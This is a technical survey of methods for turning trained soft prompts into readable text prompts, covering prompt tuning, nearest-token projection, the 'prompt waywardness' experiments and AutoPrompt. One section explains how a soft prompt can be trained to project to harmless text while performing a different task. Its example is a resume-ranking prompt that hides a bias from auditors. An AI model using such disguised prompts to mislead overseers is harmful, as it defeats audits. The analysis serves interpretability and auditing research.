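# Converting learned soft prompts into discrete text prompts

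## Soft prompts, text prompts and how a conversion is judged

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors placed before a language model's ordinary input, where a written instruction would go. Gradient descent fits the vectors to a task. They can steer a model better than a carefully written instruction, but they usually don't correspond to any string of words. Since 2021, researchers have tried several ways of turning soft prompts into text, and the text has usually performed worse than the original vectors.

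### Tokens, embeddings and the frozen model

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix E, a table with V rows, one per vocabulary token, and d columns. Each token's row is its token embedding, a fixed vector of d numbers. V is typically in the tens or hundreds of thousands, and d is typically a few thousand. The layers of the network receive only these vectors.

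That detail is what makes soft prompts possible. In the notation that Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues use in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), a text prompt of L tokens is a matrix with L rows and V columns, where each row holds a single 1 that marks the chosen token. Multiplying it by E gives L vectors of d numbers each. A soft prompt is also an L-by-d matrix, but its entries can be any real numbers. So every text prompt has an exact counterpart among the soft prompts of the same length, and almost no soft prompt has an exact counterpart among texts. (Many papers call text prompts "hard" or "discrete". The tokens need not form a readable sentence.)

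### Prompt tuning

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced the standard way of making a soft prompt. They worked with T5, a family of Google models that turn an input text into an output text. For an input X with correct answer Y, prompt tuning places a matrix P of trainable vectors in front of the embedded input, runs the joined sequence [P; X] through the network, and looks for the P that minimizes the average of

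−log Pr(Y | [P; X])

over a labelled dataset. Backpropagation carries the error through the whole network to the input, but the update changes only P. All the model's own weights, E included, stay as they were, which is what "frozen" means here.

Prefix tuning, a close relative of prompt tuning, adds a set of trainable vectors at every layer, while prompt tuning adds them only to the input (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). This difference matters for conversion because prompt-tuned vectors occupy the same place as token embeddings, so one might try to read them as words.

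Lester and colleagues tried soft prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors and used 100 by default. For the largest T5, five vectors amount to 20,480 trained numbers, against 11 billion weights in the model. More than 20 vectors brought only marginal gains, and the largest model did well with just one. Recent work stays in the same range. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) uses 20 vectors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) mostly uses 128.

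Prompt tuning the 11-billion-parameter T5 matched fine-tuning all its weights on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, with over 20,000 times fewer task-specific parameters. On smaller models, prompt tuning did worse than full fine-tuning, but a prompt-tuned T5-Large still beat GPT-3, which is over 220 times its size and was given a written prompt with a few examples.

Soft prompts can outperform text prompts partly because a text prompt holds only as many examples as fit in the model's input, whereas gradient descent can train a soft prompt on a whole dataset. Gradient descent can also produce vectors that don't match any token's embedding. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), such unusual inputs push a network into internal states outside its normal range and, when tuned, steer it very effectively. In the same study,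 however, soft prompting could not optimally adapt a predictor pretrained on coins of uniformly random bias to a mixture of just two coins.

### What lies near the trained vectors

Lester and colleagues made the first attempt to read soft prompts when they introduced the method. For each trained vector, they looked up the vocabulary tokens whose embeddings were nearest by cosine distance, which measures difference in direction. The five nearest tokens tended to form tight clusters. One cluster held "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies"; another held "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the embedding space showed no such clustering, so the researchers suggested that the prompts learn "word-like" representations.

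Some of the nearest tokens were also related to the task. When training started from the embeddings of the class labels (the answers the model must choose between), those labels often remained among the nearest tokens after training. For BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, words such as "science" and "engineering" appeared often, and about a fifth of its questions concern nature or science. In prompts of 100 vectors, several vectors often shared the same nearest tokens. However, the nearest tokens made little sense when read as a sequence.

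The persistence of class labels is weaker evidence than it looks, because a vector that starts at a label may not have moved far during training. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) reports an extreme case with OptiPrompt, another method that trains continuous prompts, in which vectors that started at token embeddings always had those same tokens as their nearest neighbours after training. The runs that Lester and colleagues started from random numbers are better evidence, because labels still turned up, typically near several vectors at once, and could not have been left over from the start.

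Replacing learned vectors with their nearest tokens can greatly reduce accuracy. In the 2023 study of information extraction prompts, OptiPrompt vectors for BERT-base reached 48.26% accuracy on T-REx, a test of factual recall, while the nearest tokens, used as a text prompt, reached 1.21%.

### Why anyone wants the text

One reason to convert a soft prompt into text is to see what it learned in training. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that since soft prompts outperform handwritten ones, a readable soft prompt could teach people to write better prompts and give some insight into how the model understands the task. Hu and colleagues train a soft prompt on a suspect dataset and convert it into text to learn what trait the dataset would pass on to a model trained on it.

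Another motive is portability. A soft prompt belongs to one model's embedding space. The same numbers may have no useful meaning in a second model, which may not even have the same d. The 2023 study moved soft prompts between models that share a width of 768 and found that they generalize extremely poorly, except between some distilled models and the teachers whose embeddings they had probably inherited. *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had more success by projecting prompts into the other model's space, but that takes an extra step for the new model, which text prompts don't need.

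Text does not necessarily transfer between models better than the soft prompt it came from. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trains prompts of one to three vectors for object detection with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. The paper then loads the vectors unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B and compares them with text descriptions distilled from the same vectors. The raw vectors did better on 18 of 20 datasets. Because the two models are related, this is only weak evidence about transfer between unrelated ones, but it is a reason to measure portability rather than assume it.

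The most practical reason to convert a soft prompt into text is that many commercial models accept text but offer no way to insert a vector. A text prompt is useful for these models even if it performs worse than the soft prompt would. Kongsomjit and colleagues derived text from soft prompts for Llama and ran it on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, where it scored higher than it had on Llama.

### Does it perform, does it describe, can a person read it?

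Someone who only wants to use a prompt through a text interface needs the text to perform well. An auditor needs it to describe what the soft prompt makes the model do. Both auditors and prompt writers need to understand it when they read it. Papers often treat these requirements as one. Lester and colleagues, for instance, define an ideally interpretable prompt as natural language that clearly describes the task, explicitly asks for a result and makes it easy to understand why the model responds as it does, but a text can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

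Performance is the easiest to test: remove the soft prompt, insert the text, and score the model on held-out examples.

A text is faithful if it describes the soft prompt. Patel and colleagues propose three measures of faithfulness, which disagree: how far each vector lies from its nearest token embedding, how much the model's output scores differ between the soft prompt and the text, and how much task performance differs. The distance measure is the least convincing, since Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts that solve one task but whose nearest tokens form text about another (a finding they call waywardness). The performance measure repeats the previous question. Comparing outputs comes closest to what an auditor needs, because a faithful text should reproduce the soft prompt's mistakes as well as its successes. Suppose a soft prompt classifies film reviews by counting exclamation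 marks. The text "classify this review as positive or negative" might score just as well without revealing to the auditor that the soft prompt relies on exclamation marks.

Real conversions have the same problem. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained their translator on task descriptions, and they acknowledge that it therefore learns to state what the task is, not how the soft prompt gets the model to solve it.

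Patel and colleagues measure readability by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token of the prompt given the tokens before it. They use GPT-2 XL as the language model. Low perplexity means the text is probable under the model. This is a rough substitute for a human reader's judgment, since a reader can learn nothing about the task from a probable string.

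Tests by Hu and colleagues show that a recovered prompt can do well on one of these properties and badly on others. They had a model generate number sequences under an instruction to love a certain animal, then tried to recover the instruction from the numbers alone. One of the methods they compared, GBDA, searches for tokens using continuous probabilities. Its text closed about 63% of the gap in prediction loss between an empty prompt and the true instruction. But the text was gibberish and named the animal in none of 20 attempts. It made the model express the preference 9% of the time, compared with 4% for an empty prompt and 98% for the true instruction.

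A readable text that performs well can also owe very little to the soft prompt. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the model describes training images with the soft prompt in place, and a second pass condenses the descriptions into an instruction. The instruction scored 12.5 in mean average precision, a detection measure that runs from 0 to 100. The same procedure without a soft prompt scored 12.2. The difference of 0.3 is an average over 20 datasets. The soft prompt helped on ten of them and hurt on the other ten, and repeated training runs in this setting vary by 20 to 28%. Without the comparison to a run with no soft prompt, the 12.5 would have looked like evidence that the instruction expressed what the soft prompt had learned.

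### Retained gain

Performance needs a scale, and the obvious one misleads. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly with no prompt, 90% with a soft prompt and 70% with the text made from it. Dividing 70 by 90 gives 78%, as if the text had kept most of what the soft prompt offered. But the model supplied the first 50 points by itself. The soft prompt added 40 and the text added 20, which is half. The retained gain is

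(score with the text − score with no prompt) / (score with the soft prompt − score with no prompt)

and in this example it is 50%. A text with no effect at all would still get a raw ratio of 56%, and a retained gain of zero.

The raw ratio also makes real conversions look better than they are. Patel and colleagues tested a small T5 on BoolQ. It scored 38% with no prompt, 62% with their best soft prompt, and 38% again with text from PEZ, a method that repeatedly maps the prompt back to real tokens during training. The table gives both measures for this and the other cases, calculated from the published scores.

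| Case | No prompt | Soft prompt | Text | Raw ratio | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50 | 90 | 70 | 78% | 50% |
| Patel and colleagues, BoolQ, PEZ text | 38 | 62 | 38 | 61% | 0% |
| *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, text written with the soft prompt | 10.8 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 85% | 44% |
| The same procedure without the soft prompt | 10.8 | 14.7 | 12.2 | 83% | 36% |

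In the detection rows, "no prompt" means a query with only the class names. The 14.7 somewhat overstates performance, because the authors used the test data to choose the position of the vectors.

Some work still reports raw ratios. Kongsomjit and colleagues report that their translated text retains 32% of the soft prompt's performance, based on scores of 0.22 and 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the correct output. A generic prompt with no information about the task scored above zero, so the text retains less than 32% of the soft prompt's gain over that generic prompt. But the text scored close to the dataset's own written task descriptions, which suggests that much of the shortfall comes from how little a short description can help this model, not from the translation.

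Retained gain is unstable when the soft prompt barely improves on no prompt, and negative when the text prompt does worse than no prompt. It can exceed 100% when the text is longer than the soft prompt or the soft prompt was poorly trained. It also doesn't measure whether the soft prompt made the model better at the task. In the BoolQ case, the two scores, 38% and 62%, add up to 100%. That would fit a model that answers "no" to every question without the soft prompt and "yes" to every question with it, in which case the gain would reflect little improvement in answering the questions.

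### Three routes to text

The most direct method is to train the soft prompt without restricting it to token embeddings, then convert it afterwards. Training can use the whole embedding space, and all the loss in performance comes from the conversion. One way to convert the prompt is nearest-token projection, which replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is closest under a stated measure.

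A second approach keeps the prompt as text during training. Some methods search directly over tokens, using gradients to propose replacements, while others maintain continuous vectors but evaluate the model only on real tokens. The result is already text, so it needs no conversion. However, the search is much harder, and the resulting tokens are often unreadable unless the objective penalizes improbable text.

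The third, called verbalization, has a language model describe the soft prompt. Researchers either ask the model that the soft prompt was trained for to describe it, or train a separate translator on pairs of soft prompts and descriptions. The description can be longer than the soft prompt and is usually fluent. But language models write fluently by default, so researchers need to check that the description's content came from the soft prompt's vectors.

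## Rounding each vector to its nearest token: the prompt waywardness experiments

Nearest-token projection replaces each vector in a soft prompt with its nearest token, so L vectors become a text prompt of L tokens. It needs no training or data, so it is the obvious method to try first. Researchers have used it to interpret soft prompts and to replace them.

### The choice of measure

"Closest" can mean several things. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosine similarity compares only their directions. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so it is larger when the directions agree and when the token's embedding is long.

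Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with embeddings a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (3, 3), and training produces the vector (0.9, 0.3).

| Token | Euclidean distance (lower is closer) | Cosine similarity (higher is closer) | Dot product (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| b | 1.14 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| c | 3.42 | 0.89 | 3.6 |

The nearest token is a under Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, but c under the dot product. The dot product doesn't even map a back to itself, because the embedding of a has a dot product of 1 with itself and 3 with c. A prompt containing only the token a would therefore be converted to c.

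Expanding the squared distance between a trained vector v and a token embedding e shows where the disagreement comes from:

‖v − e‖² = ‖v‖² − 2 v·e + ‖e‖²

The squared Euclidean distance between a prompt vector v and a token embedding e is ‖v‖² − 2v·e + ‖e‖². The first term is the same for every token, so the nearest token by Euclidean distance is the one with the largest v·e − ‖e‖²/2. The dot product leaves out the subtraction and therefore favours long embeddings. Cosine similarity instead divides v·e by the length of e. If all token embeddings had the same length, all three measures would give the same nearest token.

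Cosine similarity also ignores the trained vector's length, which can affect the model's output. *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (2026) gives an example with soft tokens that carry graph information into a language model. Rescaling them to the size of word embeddings reduced accuracy on 554 questions from 78.88% to 2.89%, about the same as a vector of zeros (3.61%). Halving their length reduced accuracy to 40.61%. Graph tokens may be more sensitive to length than ordinary soft prompts, but two vectors with the same nearest token by cosine can evidently have very different effects.

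### Training a prompt to project to the wrong text

Khashabi and colleagues wanted to know how far a soft prompt's projection could stray from its task. Their waywardness hypothesis is that for any text, even one that contradicts the task, some soft prompt of the same length projects to exactly that text and has a test loss within a small margin Δ of the best soft prompt's. Δ can depend on the prompt length, model and task, but not on the text.

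To find such prompts, they added a term to the usual prompt-tuning objective and minimized

ℓ(P) + γ · ‖P − T‖² / L

where ℓ(P) is the task loss of the soft prompt P, T holds the embeddings of the target text, and γ sets the cost of moving away from them. With γ = 0 this is ordinary prompt tuning. A very large γ would pin the prompt to the target text and ruin its accuracy. The researchers settled on γ = 0.01, which gave a reasonable compromise for every task and text they tried.

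They used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on five classification tasks: rating film reviews on two levels (SST-2) or five (SST-5), sorting news by topic (AGNews), separating subjective from objective sentences (Subj), and identifying what type of answer a question calls for (TREC). Of the 62 target texts, 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random passages from the Pile, a large text corpus, including one line of computer code. For each task and text, they trained a prompt for 2,000 steps with three random seeds and compared it with an ordinary soft prompt of the same length. Both kinds of prompt started at the embeddings of the target text.

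They then projected the trained prompts and measured word overlap with the target using F1, which combines the share of projected words that appear in the target with the share of target words that appear in the projection. The last column of the table comes from a control experiment in which the target text correctly defined the task.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary soft prompt | Accuracy, prompt held near irrelevant text | Relative loss | Word overlap with that text | Relative loss near a true definition |
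|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% | 1.0% |
| SST-5 | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| AGNews | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% | 1.4% |
| Subj | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| TREC | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% | 0.5% |

On four of the tasks, the average overlap was above 94% and the prompts lost at most 2% of their accuracy. On TREC, the overlap was 86.1% and the prompts lost 2.3% of their accuracy. At 94%, a projection usually differs from its target by one word. One prompt sorted news with 89.2% accuracy even though it projected word for word to an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. These results fall slightly short of the hypothesis, which requires an exact match and compares losses rather than accuracies.

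Raising γ increases a prompt's overlap and lowers its accuracy, but the loss in accuracy is small. On SST-2 and AGNews, the researchers could get almost perfect overlap with a relative drop in accuracy of under 1%.

The target text had some influence on accuracy. On all five tasks, accuracy fell more when the target was an instruction for another task than when it was a random passage. The average relative losses, calculated from the published figures, were 2.2% for instructions and 0.6% for random passages. This may be because the instructions pulled the model toward the other tasks. However, on four of the five tasks the prompts also reproduced the instructions more closely than the random passages, which could account for part of the difference.

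Where a projection missed its target, the wrong word sometimes suited the task. In a prompt for rating film reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and the word "Category" appeared in the projection of a news classifier. Other substitutions, such as "Messi" and "GoPro", had no obvious link to the task. The prompt with "terrible" scored 53.6%, while one that matched the target sentence exactly scored 51.2%. That would make sense if the task loss pulls vectors toward useful words and the added term holds them back, but Khashabi and colleagues print only a few examples, so it is hard to say how often the wrong word suits the task.

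Longer prompts were easier to match to a target text. On AGNews, the overlap stayed below 60% when the target had only four tokens. With 14 or more tokens, it was almost complete and accuracy fell only slightly. Fourteen vectors in GPT-2 Large contain 17,920 adjustable numbers, which leaves a lot of room to fit the task without moving any one vector far. Matching was also easier in larger models. On SST-2, the relative loss in accuracy fell from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to 0.2% with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion).

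Khashabi and colleagues found that soft prompts held near a correct description of their task did about as well as those held near irrelevant text. If a prompt's projection reflected what it does, the first group should have done better. To test this, they wrote five definitions of each task and repeated the training. The average relative loss was 1.6% for the definitions and 1.4% for the irrelevant texts, and the average accuracy over the five tasks was 81.1% and 80.7%, respectively.

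This control is limited because OpenAI did not train GPT-2 to follow instructions, and the study doesn't report how well the definitions work as ordinary text prompts. If they barely help GPT-2, keeping a prompt near them could not have helped either. A model that reliably follows written instructions might benefit more from a prompt near a true definition and lose more from one near a contradictory instruction.

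### Why so many soft prompts share one text

Infinitely many soft prompts project to the same text. For Euclidean distance, this follows from the triangle inequality. If a token's nearest neighbour in the vocabulary is at distance r, any vector less than r/2 from the token's embedding is more than r/2 from every other token's embedding, so it projects to that token. Infinitely many vectors lie within that radius. In the example above, a is 1.41 away from b, so every vector within 0.7 of (1, 0) projects to a, including (0.9, 0.3).

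The proof assumes a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the dot product doesn't. Khashabi and colleagues mention non-metric measures in a footnote as an example of "unnatural or degenerate edge cases", yet their own definition of projection uses the highest dot product. Their training objective uses squared Euclidean distance, and an appendix also describes the projection as Euclidean. Under the dot product, a token may have no region. A fourth token at (1, 1) in the example would have the embedding 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.2c. Its dot product with any vector would be a weighted average of the other three tokens' dot products, so it could never exceed the largest of them. No vector would project to this token, except in a tie. The experiments are still valid because they compare the projected text with the target directly. But the claim that infinitely many soft prompts project to every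 text depends on the measure.

Even where the claim holds, it explains only part of the result, because the infinitely many vectors around a token could all have nearly the same effect on the model. The model must also respond differently to small differences within a region. The researchers attribute this sensitivity to depth. A deeper network can compute more complicated functions of its input, and since a soft prompt enters before the first layer, the whole network can act on small changes in it. Their evidence is that larger GPT-2 models lost less accuracy. However, these models are wider as well as deeper, which gives each vector more numbers to adjust, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

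*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct support. They trained prompts of 256 vectors to make a model behave like a copy of itself that had been further trained with reinforcement learning. For one model, a 20-billion-parameter derivative of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the prompt vectors trained on mathematics had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the random tokens they had started from. The starting prompt closed 2% of the gap between the two models' next-token predictions, as measured by KL divergence, and the trained prompt closed 86.8%. The vectors may have changed in length, which cosine similarity doesn't measure, but they still pointed in almost the same directions as a string of random tokens while reproducing most of the effect of the reinforcement learning.

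### What an existence result rules out

The waywardness experiments show that misleading soft prompts exist, but not that ordinary training tends to produce them. Every wayward prompt started at the embeddings of the text it was supposed to imitate, and training penalized it for moving away. Starting there makes the matching projection much less surprising. It had little to do with the high accuracy, since Khashabi and colleagues found no meaningful difference when they started ordinary prompts from random common words instead.

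Still, the existence of wayward prompts means that a developer cannot prove what a soft prompt does by showing its projection, because a soft prompt for a quite different task could project to the same text.

Khashabi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a system that ranks resumes. A developer supplies a soft prompt meant to rank applicants by their qualifications, but the prompt puts a minority group at a disadvantage, whether by design or by accident. To reassure customers, the developer shows them the prompt's projection, a harmless definition of the task. The customers try the prompt on a few resumes and don't notice the problem if none of the resumes come from the affected group.

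This is a thought experiment, and nobody in the study trained a discriminatory prompt. Disguising a prompt takes little compute, though. Training and testing one took about six minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

Waywardness also creates a loophole for methods that try to find readable prompts by continuous optimization. Such a method might look for a soft prompt P that maximizes

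Pr(data | P) × Pr(projected text of P)

so that P performs well and its projection reads naturally. An optimizer can satisfy both terms with a soft prompt that solves the task and projects to a fluent sentence about something else. The loophole exists because the first factor scores the vectors and the second scores the text. PEZ closes it by running the model on real tokens during training, so that the performance belongs to the text itself.

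### What ordinary soft prompts project to

An auditor who trains a soft prompt on a suspect dataset doesn't have to worry that someone has disguised the prompt, and can ask whether ordinary training leaves readable traces near its vectors.

Rounding sometimes recovers recognizable traces, such as the word clusters and class labels that Lester and colleagues found near their T5 prompts. They suggest two possible reasons why several vectors often shared the same nearest tokens. The prompt may have more capacity than it needs, or the model may have trouble tying information to a particular position because the prompt lacks the sequential structure of text.

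More recent results are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues examined soft prompts for six models and found that between 84% and 100% of the vectors were still closest to their starting token. In five of the models, the vectors had moved away from that token but no other token was closer, and their median cosine similarity to it had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.34. For the GPT-OSS derivative, the median was still 0.999. Rounding these vectors to their nearest tokens would therefore mostly recover the tokens that the researchers had sampled before training.

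A vector can move this far and keep the same nearest token. If it moves at right angles to its starting embedding until the cosine between them falls to 0.3, it has travelled about three times the length of that embedding. But a space with thousands of dimensions has many directions that lead toward no particular token. The vectors probably moved in such directions, so no other token became closer than the starting one.

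*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* shows in a small experiment that projection can reveal little about a soft prompt. The researchers trained a ten-vector prompt for Qwen3-VL-2B, used as a text-only model, on each of four arithmetic tasks: adding or multiplying one-digit or two-digit numbers. The input was a bare list of numbers with no instruction, so the soft prompt had to convey the operation. Accuracy on new examples was between 86% and 100%. Yet all 40 vectors had the same nearest token by cosine similarity, a rare musical symbol, at about 0.8. The addition and multiplication prompts therefore project to the same text, that symbol repeated ten times.

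Once the addition and multiplication prompts are rounded to the same ten symbols, a model that always picks the most probable token must give the same answer for 53 and 93 with either prompt. That answer can't be both the sum, 146, and the product, 4,929.

The nearest tokens can also be nonsense. For *WARP* (2021), an early method of training continuous prompts, the nearest tokens by cosine similarity were mostly word fragments and strings of symbols. Some were the mask token that several of the prompts started from.

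Projecting a soft prompt onto text tokens can miss recognizable information that its vectors hold. In its object-detection experiments, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* removed the object's name from the query, so that the soft prompt had to stand in for it. The text tokens nearest to the learned vectors stayed close to where the vectors had started, but the image patches with the nearest embeddings showed the object.

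None of these ordinary projections resemble the fluent but wrong sentences of the waywardness experiments. They are mostly uninformative.

### Accuracy after rounding

Khashabi and colleagues never ran the projected text as a prompt, so the waywardness paper is not evidence that rounding a soft prompt destroys its accuracy. One of its tables prints projected texts next to accuracies, but those accuracies were measured with the original soft prompts. An instruction about combining two facts would presumably make a poor news classifier, though the study doesn't test this.

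In most direct measurements elsewhere, rounding performs badly. In the 2023 study of information extraction prompts, it removed almost all the accuracy. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, trained a soft suffix to make a model answer in German and got no German responses after rounding it to the nearest tokens by cosine similarity.

Zhang and colleagues' results imply a similar loss, although they didn't test the rounded text. Most of the vectors round to the tokens they started from, so rounding mostly restores the starting prompt. For the GPT-OSS derivative, that starting prompt closed almost none of the gap.

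*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports the most detailed measurement. It took trained prompts of one to three vectors for nine object-detection datasets, replaced each vector with its nearest token by cosine similarity, and tested the result without further training. The average detection score was 8.9 with no soft prompt, 13.1 with the soft prompt and 9.9 with the rounded text, so rounding kept 1.0 of the 4.2-point gain, or 24%.

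The paper describes this result more favourably. Its main text claims that rounding keeps most of the adaptation, but an appendix puts the share at roughly 33%. That figure is an average over only the six datasets on which the rounded text beat having no prompt. It excludes two on which the text did worse than no prompt, and a dental dataset on which nothing worked. Selecting the successes after seeing the results inflates the average. Among the six, the retained gain ranged from 13% on a document dataset to 55% on a dataset of wood defects.

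It is also unclear how much of the remaining gain came from what the vectors had learned. All the vectors started at the embedding of a single space, and the researchers note that the closest text token is usually still that space. In many cases the rounded prompt may therefore have been just an extra space or two beside the image. Random variation in the evaluation is too small to explain the largest improvements, such as the rise from 14.2 to 17.6 on a lacrosse dataset. But the researchers give no score for arbitrary tokens in the same position, which would show whether inserting anything there helps.

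Replacing the vectors with their nearest image patches gave an average of 5.3, worse than using text or no prompt. On three datasets the model produced no usable detections. The patches can be poor replacements for a vector even when they show what it represents, as they did in the experiment with the missing object names.

One-shot rounding has two weaknesses that help explain these losses. It chooses each token independently, although the model processes them all together. It also minimizes the distance between embeddings rather than the change in the model's output, so a small step to the nearest token can undo much of what training achieved, even when a more distant token might have preserved it. Finding that token requires running the model on candidate texts, which one-shot rounding does not do.

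## Searching over tokens with gradients: AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt keeps a text prompt throughout training, uses gradients to guess which token swaps would help, and runs the model on the most promising ones. It never produces a soft prompt, so its text can't describe one, but its results show how well text prompts can perform when the search is over text from the start.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed AutoPrompt to find out what a model knows before any fine-tuning. They worked with BERT-base (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa-large (355 million), both masked language models, which predict the missing word in a text.

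### A template with a blank

A template joins the input, a few "trigger tokens" and a blank. The trigger tokens are the same for every input, and they are what the search optimizes. With the best template for RoBERTa, the film review "a real joy." becomes

a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___

The model assigns a probability to every token that could fill the blank. To turn these into a probability for a class y, such as "positive", Shin and colleagues add up the probabilities of a set of label tokens V_y:

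p(y | prompt) = Σ p(blank = w | prompt), summed over all w in V_y

For factual questions, the answer is the label token. For sentiment, AutoPrompt trains a small classifier to predict the class from the model's internal vector at the blank, applies it to the output embedding of each vocabulary token, and keeps the highest-scoring tokens for each class. For RoBERTa, this gave "marvelous" and "philanthrop" for positive reviews and "worse" and "incompetence" for negative ones.

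### Scoring every token at once

Trying every swap would be slow. With a five-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 250,000 single-token swaps, and each would need its own run of the model.

AutoPrompt avoids most of these runs with a shortcut from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who used it to find character changes that make a text classifier fail. Let g be the gradient of log p(y | prompt) with respect to the embedding at one trigger position. If the position now holds a token with embedding e_old, putting in token w changes the log-probability by approximately

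(e_w − e_old) · g

The term e_old · g is the same for every w, so the tokens can be ranked by e_w · g alone. One forward and one backward pass compute g, and multiplying the embedding matrix by g scores the whole vocabulary. HotFlip takes the gradient with respect to the token's one-hot vector. This gives the same scores because, as *ADAPT* (2026) notes, that vector times the embedding matrix is the token's embedding.

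The full search works as follows:

1. Fill every trigger position with the model's mask token.
2. Run a batch of labelled examples forward and backward to get g at one position.
3. Score every vocabulary token by e_w · g and keep the k highest.
4. Run the model on a second batch with each of the k candidates in place, and keep the one that gives the correct labels the highest probability.
5. Repeat for other positions, checking the prompt on development data after each iteration, and return the best prompt found.

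Shin and colleagues tried values of k between 10 and 100. Their search over settings for sentiment analysis took two days on eight graphics cards.

Step 4 matters because the estimate in step 3 is a straight-line approximation. Take the three-token vocabulary from the previous section, with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (3, 3). Suppose the position holds a, the gradient there is g = (0.1, 0.6), and the label's log-probability for a vector v at that position is actually

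−1.5 + g · (v − a) − 0.2 ‖v − a‖²

| Token | Score e_w · g | Estimated log-probability | Actual log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (current) | 0.1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| b | 0.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| c | 2.1 | +0.5 | −2.1 |

The estimate ranks c first by a wide margin and gives it a log-probability above zero, which would mean a probability greater than 1. In fact, c makes the prompt worse, because it is so far from a that the curvature outweighs the slope. With k = 1, the search would test only c and miss the improvement, but with k = 2 it would also test b and choose it. Because the score is a dot product, it can favour long embeddings, as projection by dot product does.

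The estimate is also unreliable in practice. In a document-retrieval setting, *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) found that the gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time and in its top ten 58% of the time. Even with perfect scores, the search would miss two swaps that help only when made together, because it changes one token at a time. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy search is sometimes brittle.

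### Sentiment and inference

Shin and colleagues tested AutoPrompt on SST-2, where the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and on SICK-E, where it decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the frozen model's internal vectors. The figures are test accuracies in percent, first for BERT and then for RoBERTa.

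| Task | Handwritten prompt | AutoPrompt | Linear probe | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 63.2 / 85.2 | 82.3 / 91.4 | 83.4 / 88.8 | 93.5 / 96.7 |
| SICK-E, standard | – | 62.3 / 65.0 | 68.0 / 72.6 | 86.7 / – |
| SICK-E, three balanced classes | – | 55.4 / 69.3 | 49.5 / 49.4 | 84.0 / – |
| SICK-E, two balanced classes | – | 85.7 / 87.3 | 91.9 / 91.1 | 95.6 / – |

On SST-2, AutoPrompt beat the handwritten prompt by 19 points with BERT and 6 with RoBERTa. Some of this gain may come from the label tokens rather than the trigger tokens. The handwritten prompt, "this movie was ___", used one label word per class ("terrible" and "fantastic"), while AutoPrompt could use up to five. Going from one label token to three raised AutoPrompt's accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while changing the number of trigger tokens had little effect.

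The inference results are weaker than the paper suggests. AutoPrompt scored 8 to 10 points below fine-tuned BERT on the two-class task, though the paper describes them as comparable. On the standard dataset, AutoPrompt scored only 6 to 8 points above the 56.7% that always choosing the most common class would score. In preliminary tests on two other datasets, one for paraphrase and one for entailment, neither handwritten prompts nor AutoPrompt did considerably better than chance.

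### Retrieving facts

AutoPrompt's best-known result is on factual recall. LAMA, a benchmark from 2019, tests whether a model can complete statements such as "Dante was born in ___". AutoPrompt used a part of LAMA that covers 41 relations, such as place of birth, with up to 1,000 facts each. With LAMA's handwritten prompts, BERT answered correctly 31.1% of the time.

*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) found better wordings by mining text and paraphrasing. Its best single prompts, known as LPAQA, reached 34.1%, and combining several prompts per relation raised this to 39.6%. AutoPrompt used one prompt per relation and reached 42.9% with five trigger tokens and 43.3% with seven. Shin and colleagues trained each prompt on up to 1,000 facts that don't appear in the test. They concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates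 suggested.

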